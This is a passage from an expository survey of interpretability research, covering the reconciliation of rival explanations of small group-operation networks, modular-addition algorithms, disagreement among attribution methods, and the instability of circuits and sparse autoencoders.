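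Barbiero and colleagues respond to Murphy (2023), who, by their account, holds that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. The main reason they discuss is that what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four symmetries refer to the user, so one definition can apply everywhere and give different results for different people. This is a fair answer to the claim that no such definition could exist, but it takes the user's possible mental models as given, and identifying them is most of the work. They also call it a hypothesis that four symmetries are enough. Murphy's view may therefore survive in a weaker form, in which a general definition exists but parts of it have to be specified separately for every user and task.

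*GFGE*, the General Framework for Generating Explanations (Zhong, 2026), describes how someone produced an explanation, without trying to define a good one. It sorts the steps into five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model's mechanism, recording its outputs, running additional analysis, and selecting what to tell the audience. It also records each claim's source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

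Zhong's framework can separate explanations that look identical. A rule such as "reject the loan if income is below 20,000" may be one that the model itself applies, or it may come from a simpler model trained to imitate the original. Zhong classifies the first as reading the mechanism and the second as additional analysis, which makes clear that only the first reports what the model actually does. The framework also covers circuits. Finding the components counts as reading the mechanism, and testing their causal role counts as additional analysis.

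GFGE therefore covers more schools than causal abstraction, but it translates less. Two contradictory claims about where a network stores $S$ could both have complete records, and the framework provides no way to derive one from the other or to show that they conflict. Zhong says that a successful mapping doesn't establish that an explanation is correct or that anyone understood it. Zhong alone chose and coded the three methods used to compare GFGE with two existing XAI frameworks, and there was no user study. Records like these would still be useful alongside the list that Joshi and colleagues propose, since the records show where a claim came from and the list gives other possible explanations for the evidence.

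### When concepts have to translate

All these proposals leave it to researchers to find a translation. A result from the theory of idealised agents gives conditions under which a translation must exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when one agent can be sure that another agent's hidden, or latent, variables contain the information in its own. The two agents make the same predictions about some observable data but explain the data with different latent variables.

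In the simplest case the data have two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the agent's latent variable $\Lambda$ has to meet two conditions. It must account for everything the parts have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

Either part alone must also be enough to work out $\Lambda$. If the two parts are long series of flips of the same coin, the coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Given the bias, one series doesn't help predict the other, and either series is enough to estimate the bias.

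Now suppose the other agent uses a different variable, $\Lambda'$, which also accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given $\Lambda'$. Since $\Lambda$ can be calculated from either part, it must be independent of itself given $\Lambda'$, which is only possible if $\Lambda'$ fixes its value. The other agent's variable therefore contains all the information in $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the conditions are necessary for such a guarantee. They apply this to successive scientific theories. If an old theory uses variables of this kind, a new theory that explains the same interactions must have a counterpart for them. Where the conditions hold, Kuhn's worry about untranslatable terms doesn't arise.

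The theorem applies to ideal agents whose predictions agree completely, but the predictions of interpretability schools don't. It also doesn't identify which of the other agent's words corresponds to $\Lambda$. And many useful variables fail its conditions. In the addition network, $S$ isn't a natural latent of the first two inputs, because their sum can't be calculated from either number alone. $S$ would be a natural latent of two separate groups of neurons if each group held a copy of $S$ and they had nothing else in common. Any school that fully explained why those groups vary together would then need a variable, or a combination of variables, from which $S$ could be calculated.

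## How were rival explanations of the same small network reconciled?

Researchers can use formal languages such as causal abstraction to state a translation between two explanations, but they still have to find it. One such case was a dispute over how some very small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda gave an explanation based on matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm for the same task, based on dividing the group into blocks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, worked out how the two accounts were related and found structure that both had missed.

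All three teams worked in MI, so this was a dispute within one school. They agreed that an explanation should describe the algorithm in the weights, but they proposed different algorithms.

### Six permutations

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of three objects form a group called $S_3$. We write 231 for the permutation that moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and we write $xy$ for doing $y$ and then $x$. If $y$ is 132 and $x$ is 213, then $xy$ is 231.

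The networks in the dispute learned larger groups, mainly $S_5$, the 120 permutations of five objects. A network receives $x$ and $y$ and gives every possible answer $z$ a score:

$$f(z \mid x,y) = w_b(z) + \sum_i w_u^i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w_l^i(x) + w_r^i(y)\big]$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $w_b$ is a bias that doesn't depend on the input. Each neuron $i$ has three lists of weights, one each for the left input, the right input and the output, and each list has one number per permutation. For $S_3$ each list would contain only six numbers, so we can write out what each explanation predicts.

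Chughtai and colleagues used representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. $S_3$ has three irreducible representations. One assigns 1 to every permutation. Another assigns 1 to the even permutations (123, 231 and 312) and $-1$ to the three that swap two objects. The third, called the standard representation, comes from numbering the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation of the corners is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a $2 \times 2$ matrix.

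They found that each list of weights is a weighted sum of the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation. If a neuron uses the standard representation of $S_3$, its three weights for even permutations must add up to zero, and so must its three weights for swaps. They proposed that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them and scores each $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for $xyz^{-1}$. With the standard representation of $S_3$, the score is 2 for the right answer and 0 or $-1$ for the others.

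Stander and colleagues used cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as 123 and 132, which both leave object 1 where it is. Its cosets divide the larger group into equal-sized blocks. In this example there are three blocks, each containing the two permutations that send object 1 to the same place. The researchers found that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant within each coset of some subgroup. For the subgroup in the example, the six weights should form three pairs, with nearly equal values in each pair.

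Neither property implies the other, as three made-up lists of weights show.

| Permutation | Object 1 goes to | Type | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | place 1 | even | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 132 | place 1 | swap | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 231 | place 2 | even | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 213 | place 2 | swap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 312 | place 3 | even | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 321 | place 3 | swap | 0 | 0 | −1 |

List A fits the matrix account because its even weights and its swap weights each add up to zero, but it isn't constant on the cosets. List B is constant on the cosets, but its even weights add up to 3, so it doesn't fit the matrix account. Only list C fits the matrix account and is constant on the cosets.

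The neurons in the networks that Wu and colleagues trained were like list C. They proved that a list has both properties exactly when it has the form $a^\top \rho(g)\, b$, where $\rho(g)$ is the matrix for permutation $g$, $a$ is a fixed vector, and $b$ belongs to a finite set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. They call such a set a $\rho$-set; the corners of the triangle are an example for $S_3$. Each earlier team had therefore found a real property of single neurons.

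Stander and colleagues had tried to derive the matrix property from the coset property but only partly succeeded. A list that is constant on cosets can include an added constant, as list B does, and the coset property alone doesn't explain why trained neurons lack that constant.

### How the neurons work together

Describing single neurons isn't enough to explain how the network finds the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step unexplained. Stander and colleagues had noticed that a neuron switches off when the right answer lies in a particular coset, and that its output weights are lower for answers in that coset. But many sets of weights fit that description, and some would make the network perform badly. Their account also left out the bias.

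Wu and colleagues found that neurons work in teams. For each ordered pair of vectors $b_i, b_j$ in a $\rho$-set there is a neuron (or several that add up to one) with weights

$$w_l(x) = b_i^\top \rho(x)\,a, \qquad w_r(y) = -a^\top \rho(y)\,b_j, \qquad w_u(z) = -b_i^\top \rho(z)\,b_j$$

up to scaling. The direction $a$ is the same for the whole team. With three corners, $S_3$ needs nine neurons.

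The height of corner $k$ is $a^\top b_k$. In this example, the three corners have heights 1, 0 and $-1$. The neuron for the pair $(i,j)$ subtracts the height of the corner where $y$ puts object $j$ from the height of the corner that $x$ moves to place $i$. If $xy$ sends $j$ to $i$, these are the same corner, so the difference is zero and the neuron is off. If the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that sends $j$ to $i$ and slightly raises the others.

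In the earlier example, $x$ is 213, $y$ is 132 and the right answer is 231. Three of the nine neurons are on. The first has strength 1 and lowers the scores of answers that send object 2 to place 1. The second has strength 2 and lowers the scores of those that send object 2 to place 2. The third has strength 1 and lowers the scores of those that send object 3 to place 2. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, a neuron of strength $s$ subtracts $s$ from the scores it lowers and adds $s/2$ to the rest.

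| Answer | Moves that active neurons lower | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | none | 2 |
| 132 | 3 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 213 | 2 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 123 | 2 to 2 | −1 |
| 312 | 2 to 1 and 3 to 2 | −1 |
| 321 | 2 to 2 | −1 |

The network finds the answer by elimination, much as in the coset account, and the matrices determine how strongly each neuron acts. The trace formula gives the same answer the highest score but would give the other answers scores of 0, 0, 0, $-1$ and $-1$, so it isn't quite what this circuit computes.

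Every other pair of inputs gives the same six scores in a different order, because the score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, and it means that checking one pair of inputs is enough to verify all 36.

The new account also explained a puzzle in Chughtai and colleagues' data. $S_5$ has two irreducible representations made of $4 \times 4$ matrices, and networks learn one much more often than the other, which matrix size can't explain. The smallest $\rho$-set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the rare one, so a complete team needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations of $S_5$, the smaller a representation's smallest $\rho$-set, the more often networks learn it. Which representations a particular network will learn still varies with its random starting weights, and *Math for AI safety*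 (2026) lists predicting them as an open problem.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had developed earlier in 2024. They turned each explanation into a verifier, a program that receives a network's weights and a description of what each neuron supposedly does. It returns a percentage that the network's accuracy is certain to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the description is wrong, so a bad explanation can only produce a useless guarantee, never a false one. The verifier works in four steps:

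1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its right answer beats the runner-up.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the real network can't stray far enough to close the margin.

In the $S_3$ example the margin is 1.5. If no score in the real network is off by more than 0.7, the right answer gets at least 1.3 and its closest rival at most 1.2, so the right answer must score highest. If scores might be off by 0.8, the verifier can't count that input as correct, although the network may well get it right.

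Anyone can find the exact accuracy of such a small network by running it on every input. For a group $G$ and a network with $m$ neurons, the time this takes grows as $m|G|^3$. An explanation should reduce this time, because someone who understands the network can skip steps. Bi-equivariance lets the verifier check the idealised network with a single input pair, so the time for the whole procedure grows as $m|G|^2$.

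Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with 128 neurons each on $S_5$, using 40 per cent of the 14,400 input pairs. Checking accuracy by brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean of 100 per cent. The $\rho$-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. Its guarantees were mostly either very high or very low, with a mean of 50.4 per cent. The coset verifier guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. The coset account doesn't cover the bias, but its verifier also guaranteed nothing for networks trained without one.

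The threefold saving excludes the time needed to find the explanation. An automated procedure labelled the neurons. Because one of its steps was unreliable, the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. Selecting labels this way doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because no labels can make a verifier overstate the accuracy. But the method isn't a practical way to save time on a network of this size.

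When the researchers inspected the networks, they found another 45 that the $\rho$-set explanation doesn't fit. In some, the direction $a$ varies from neuron to neuron, so the scores depend on the inputs in a more complicated way. These networks tended to have larger weights and higher loss, a measure of error that takes the network's confidence into account. Training may have left them stuck with a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs $b_i, b_j$ have no neuron, and the researchers can only speculate about how these networks reach high accuracy. The 55 networks that do fit had a mean guarantee of 91.7 per cent. The explanation fit slightly less often for $S_4$, where 48 per cent of networks departed from it, and much less often for the group of even permutations of five objects, where 78 per cent did.

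All 100 networks trained on $S_5$ had the two properties that the earlier teams had found. The older claims therefore apply to more networks, while the newer one applies to only about half but explains more about them. The researchers discovered this gap only because their proofs kept failing.

### How fair was the test?

A high guarantee is hard to dispute because it is a mathematical proof about the actual weights, whoever wrote the program. A guarantee of 0 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it means that someone tried and failed to turn an informal explanation into a proof. In this case, the people who tried were proposing a rival explanation. Wu and colleagues admit that their coset verifier may have been too pessimistic about details that the coset account leaves open.

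Neither earlier team had used such proofs to defend its account of these networks, so the test was independent in that sense, but not entirely. Gross co-wrote the reconciliation, and Chan had helped write both the paper that introduced the method and the original matrix account. Louis Jaburi, another co-author of the reconciliation, later championed such proofs with Ayonrinde.

Intervening on the network, the more familiar test, was worse at telling the explanations apart. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with several interventions on networks trained on $S_5$. They exchanged the left and right input weights, flipped signs, replaced ReLU with the absolute value and added noise. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except the trivial one and itself, so the network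 can't be using cosets in Stander and colleagues' sense. The effects still went in the same direction. Exchanging the inputs cut accuracy to 1 per cent on $S_5$ and 3.85 per cent on addition modulo 53, and flipping the sign of one input cut it to zero on both. The intervention results were therefore little evidence for the coset account, although different results could have counted against it.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

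Addition modulo $n$ had produced a similar disagreement. Nanda and others reported in 2023 that networks place each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $2\pi f a/n$ for some frequency $f$. They thought the networks then add the angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and described a second one, the pizza, in which the network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle.

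On an ordinary clock face, where $n$ is 12, the clock algorithm adds 3 and 5 by starting at 3 and turning five hours further, to 8. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between 3 and 5, which lies towards 4. The numbers 9 and 11 also add up to 8 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies towards 10, on the opposite side. An answer of 8 therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, from 4 to 10. The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies.

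Zhong and colleagues associated the clock algorithm with transformers that learn where to direct their attention, and the pizza algorithm with transformers whose attention is fixed and uniform. Some networks seemed to contain both. These findings posed a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem breaks a large sum into small ones. Suppose we want $11 + 12$ modulo 15. Since $15 = 3 \times 5$, we can work with remainders:

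1. Divided by 3, the numbers leave 2 and 0, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14.
2. Divided by 5, they leave 1 and 2, so the answer leaves 3. It must be 3, 8 or 13.
3. Only 8 is in both lists.

Both lists are cosets. A neuron whose weights follow a cosine wave can pick out a coset if the wave's frequency divides $n$. With $n = 15$ and frequency 5, the wave repeats every three numbers, so it takes the same value at 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14.

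If $n$ is prime, no such frequency exists. A wave with frequency 5 modulo 13 never repeats exactly, but eight places after a peak it is almost as high, because $5 \times 8 = 40$, which is 1 more than a multiple of 13. Three steps of 8 in each direction from 8 reach 3, 11 and 6 one way and 0, 5 and 10 the other. A wave that peaks at 8 is positive on these seven numbers, including 8 itself, and negative on the other six. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

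The network combines several frequencies by adding up their waves. In their simplified model, the score of answer $k$ is

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k - a - b)}{n}\right)$$

For $11 + 10$ modulo 13, frequencies 1 and 5 together give the right answer, 8, a score of 2. The next-highest scores are about 0.69 each, for the answers 5, 6, 10 and 11.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$. By their formula, when $n = 59$, five randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. When $n = 5{,}900$, nine are enough. The networks they trained followed this pattern, whether the architecture was supposed to produce clocks or pizzas.

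McCracken and colleagues removed detail until the accounts looked the same, whereas Wu and colleagues, in the work on permutations, added detail until the two accounts fitted together. They compare the result to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Such a description can be true without explaining much. Any cosine wave is positive on some run of neighbouring steps, so a neuron that follows such a wave must be active on an approximate coset. The substantial findings are that neurons in all these architectures follow such waves and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly.

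McCracken and colleagues also treat the coset circuits in permutation networks as support for their account, and say Stander and colleagues' work refutes the matrix account's claim to universality. Wu and colleagues' results don't support that conclusion, since the matrix property held in every network they examined. However, if networks that add modulo 53 use approximate cosets, Stander and colleagues' interventions may have detected something real that their own definition was too strict to include.

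### Has the unification lasted?

The clearest endorsement comes from the same group. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes all five authors from the earlier paper, goes further and argues that clocks don't arise naturally at all. The team downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks, and looked at the activations of all the neurons that share a frequency, before the ReLU step. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from a pizza. If so, the two kinds of network not only share an abstract algorithm but also carry it out in nearly the same way.

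In the researchers' own statistics on hundreds of trained networks, the two transformer types differed significantly on every measure. The difference was small for the measure of where neurons are most active, on which their argument mainly relies, but large for one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate clocks from pizzas. Some neurons in the supposed clock networks also carried an extra term that depends on the sum of the inputs, which is what a clock computes. "Nearly the same", a phrase from one of the researchers' headings, is therefore a better summary than their claim that the clock doesn't occur.

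No independent team appears to have tested the Chinese Remainder account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites all three papers on permutation networks together as evidence that representation theory is useful for describing such circuits, but its review of related work doesn't mention the Chinese Remainder paper.

Their own theorem supports part of what Wu and colleagues found. They proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. They also derived a relation between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had observed in trained networks. The proof assumes that the network is trained on every input pair and uses squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function. The theorem gives a reason to expect the matrix property, but as stated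 it doesn't yield $\rho$-sets, so it doesn't explain the coset property.

### What language models lack

Wu and colleagues used the same task and architecture as both earlier teams, so nobody could attribute the disagreement to a difference between networks. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the dispute as an argument for auditing research and call the two accounts incomparable because of the methods behind them. That is hard to reconcile with a proof that relates the two accounts exactly. Researchers who study language models could also agree on a model and a set of prompts, which would be easier to arrange than anything else that helped here.

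Access to networks is a bigger problem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could download the networks at the centre of the earlier dispute, and Wu and colleagues trained 100 of their own on a single graphics processor. If Wu and colleagues had trained only one, it could easily have fit their explanation, and they would not have learned that nearly half don't. Anyone can inspect a language model whose developer has published the weights, but the weights of many leading models are private. Training a hundred copies of a large model to see how often an explanation holds would also be far too expensive.

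The task was easier to analyze because every input had one right answer and mathematicians had already worked out all the subgroups and irreducible representations of $S_5$. This gave the researchers a complete list of structures to look for, and they could then prove that a neuron with both known properties must have the form they proposed. Nobody has a comparable list of the structures a language model might use, and many prompts have no single right continuation.

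It isn't clear what could replace the proofs. They are useful because they don't require running a network on every input, which would be impossible for a language model, but researchers don't yet know how to scale them up. Even on $S_5$, Wu and colleagues couldn't prove a meaningful limit on a network's loss, the quantity developers usually train language models to reduce. Researchers who compare explanations of language models therefore rely mostly on interventions. But on these small networks, the interventions that seemed to confirm the coset account gave much the same results for a group with no cosets to find.

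## When two methods disagree about a model, must one of them be wrong?

The two accounts of the permutation networks each described a real property of the neurons, even though they looked incompatible. People who use attribution methods at work often encounter such conflicts and rarely have a proof to settle them.

### What data scientists did about it

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Hardly anyone compared the scores directly, because the methods use different scales. The data scientists worried when two methods picked different inputs as most important, ranked them differently, or gave the same input opposite signs.

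The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, uses "feature" to mean a part of the input. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the $k$ inputs to which two methods give the largest scores, ignoring the sign, it is

$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model approved a loan, and we take the top four inputs from each.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
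|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | age (−) |
| 3 | age (+) | debt (−) |
| 4 | savings (+) | job (+) |

Three inputs are in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Of those, only income and debt have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.5. Only income has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.25.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. For one dataset, which covers criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, and random lists would agree on 71 per cent on average. Rank agreement, by contrast, can understate how similar two lists are. It falls to zero if one method puts an extra input at the top and keeps the rest in the same order.

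Even so, some of the disagreement was too large to attribute to the measures. The researchers compared six methods, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions on altered copies of an input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores. On a classifier of news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of regions had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that score single pixels was 0.001.

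In a separate online study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations of a prediction about a defendant. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP about two thirds of the time it was offered, and Gradient × Input only 7 per cent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third, they said one explanation better matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor reason to prefer an explanation if the purpose is to find out whether the model does something unexpected. Of the fourteen participants who said they met such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

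None of the models in this study was a transformer, so its figures are a poor guide to how often attribution methods disagree about current language models. The reasons for disagreement remain more relevant than the figures.

### One curve, three slopes

Two of the same researchers helped to explain much of the conflict. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods all fit a simple function $g$, usually a linear one, to the model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

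$$g^* = \arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a chosen neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, the measure of mismatch, or both.

Take $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$. The gradient there is 0. If we instead fit a straight line to the curve between −1 and 1 by least squares, its slope is

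$$\frac{\int_{-1}^{1} x \cdot x^3\,dx}{\int_{-1}^{1} x^2\,dx} = \frac{2/5}{2/3} = 0.6$$

If we keep the interval but fit the line to the curve's slope rather than its height, we get the average gradient, which is 1.

| Line | Slope | Prediction at 0.1 (true value 0.001) | Prediction at 1 (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Least squares from −1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
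| Average gradient from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Tiny changes in $x$ don't matter, but the best straight-line summary of the whole interval has a slope of 0.6, so someone who says that $x$ doesn't matter and someone who says that it does are both right about what they measured.

This also explains a pattern in the earlier data. Krishna and colleagues had found that the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and that Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. For the model $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, the first pair gives 2, the rate at which the output changes with $x$. The second gives 6, which is how much higher the output is than at $x = 0$.

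Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Unless the model is as simple as $g$, any $g$ that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other. They confirmed this on a network that predicts life expectancy, by altering the inputs each method rated as unimportant and checking how little the prediction changed. When they set those inputs to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Gradient × Input did best. When they added noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Researchers who use such a test to decide which method is more faithful therefore partly determine the result when they choose how to alter the inputs.

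Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model exactly when it is linear. For continuous inputs, this favours methods that return 2 over those that return 6. But 6 is a correct answer to a reasonable question, so the recommendation only helps people who want to know the rate. The theory also leaves out several popular methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. And the author of a bad explanation can excuse it by saying it describes a different neighbourhood, unless they named the neighbourhood before seeing the test results.

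An accurate local answer can also provide almost no information about the function as a whole. For example, $x^3$, $-x^3$ and a constant function all have a gradient of 0 at $x = 0$. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the general point that a single local explanation of a complex model provides no information about its decision function unless we can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby.

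*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that attribution methods agree about them. This could help if the training makes the model simpler around each input, because the methods' local scores would then be informative. Agreement alone would be weak evidence that the methods are right, since they can share a flaw.

### When the question is the same

Sometimes two teams ask the same question about the same network, apply the same standard, and reach different answers that both meet it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one meets the standards.

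One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both approaches always give the same output, but their intermediate results can differ. When both inputs are true, the first check in the first approach succeeds, while both checks in the second fail.

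The researchers searched the network's possible circuits and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in several consistent ways. The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found several places in the network that implemented each one perfectly, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Sutter and colleagues needed flexible alignment maps to get their result, but these researchers only had to match algorithms to groups of neurons.

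Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and method of simplification but name different algorithms or different locations. Two incompatible explanations can both be true, because a network can do the same job twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the smallest such case. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One team switches off $B$, sees that the output is still right, and reports $A$ as the circuit. Another switches off $A$ and reports $B$. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and equally small, and since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, the teams can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

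Setting one node by hand does separate the candidates:

| Experiment | Network's output | $A$ alone predicts | $B$ alone predicts | $A$ and $B$ together predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes survives. Each team had found a working circuit but was wrong to call it the only one.

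If one candidate explanation fits the network perfectly, further experiments can rule out rivals but never add any. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal a difference between the candidates. Backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and researchers have seen language models compensate for the removal of a component that had seemed important.

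### Methods that disagree with themselves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, and the random seed that sets them affects what it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. When SAEs with 131,000 units were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, only 30 per cent of the units were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with the common sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than a newer type that keeps only the most active units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

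*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this look less damaging. For each unit, the team estimated how likely a similar one was to appear in another training run. The stable units carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

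Even the unstable units reflected structure that recurred between runs. For example, two SAEs may describe the same plane in a model's activation space, one with directions at 0 and 90 degrees and the other with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each unit in one SAE is then 45 degrees from its closest match in the other, so a search for shared units would find none. Two teams whose SAE units don't match should therefore compare the spaces that groups of units span before concluding that they have found different things. Equally good performance wouldn't show that their SAEs had learned the same features, because, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible.

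Circuits vary too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) began with exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small, an older language model. A connection's score typically varied from one prompt to the next by about half its average size. With a popular fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the score's average size.

They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones.

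Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one task, a small Llama model had to name a later year than the one in its prompt. One choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections, and another gave a circuit of 10. The reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections. Yet the circuits were about equally faithful, differing from the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

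On another task, choosing the right name in a sentence, the circuits for the same model differed from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so the disagreement among those circuits mostly shows that the search failed, not that many good explanations exist. Méloux and colleagues stress that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since more data or a better approximation might remove some of it. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A stable circuit could still be incorrect, because a biased method can return the same wrong answer every time.

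### Explanations as estimates

The dead salmon was real. In 2009, neuroscientists put one in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responses" in its brain with an analysis that was standard at the time. They had tested so many locations that some were bound to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to answer questions about the network. Researchers would have to state three things:

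- the queries $\mu$, meaning which questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts;
- the class of candidates $\mathcal{E}$, such as linear probes or circuits;
- the error measure $D$, which compares the explanation's answers with the network's.

The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

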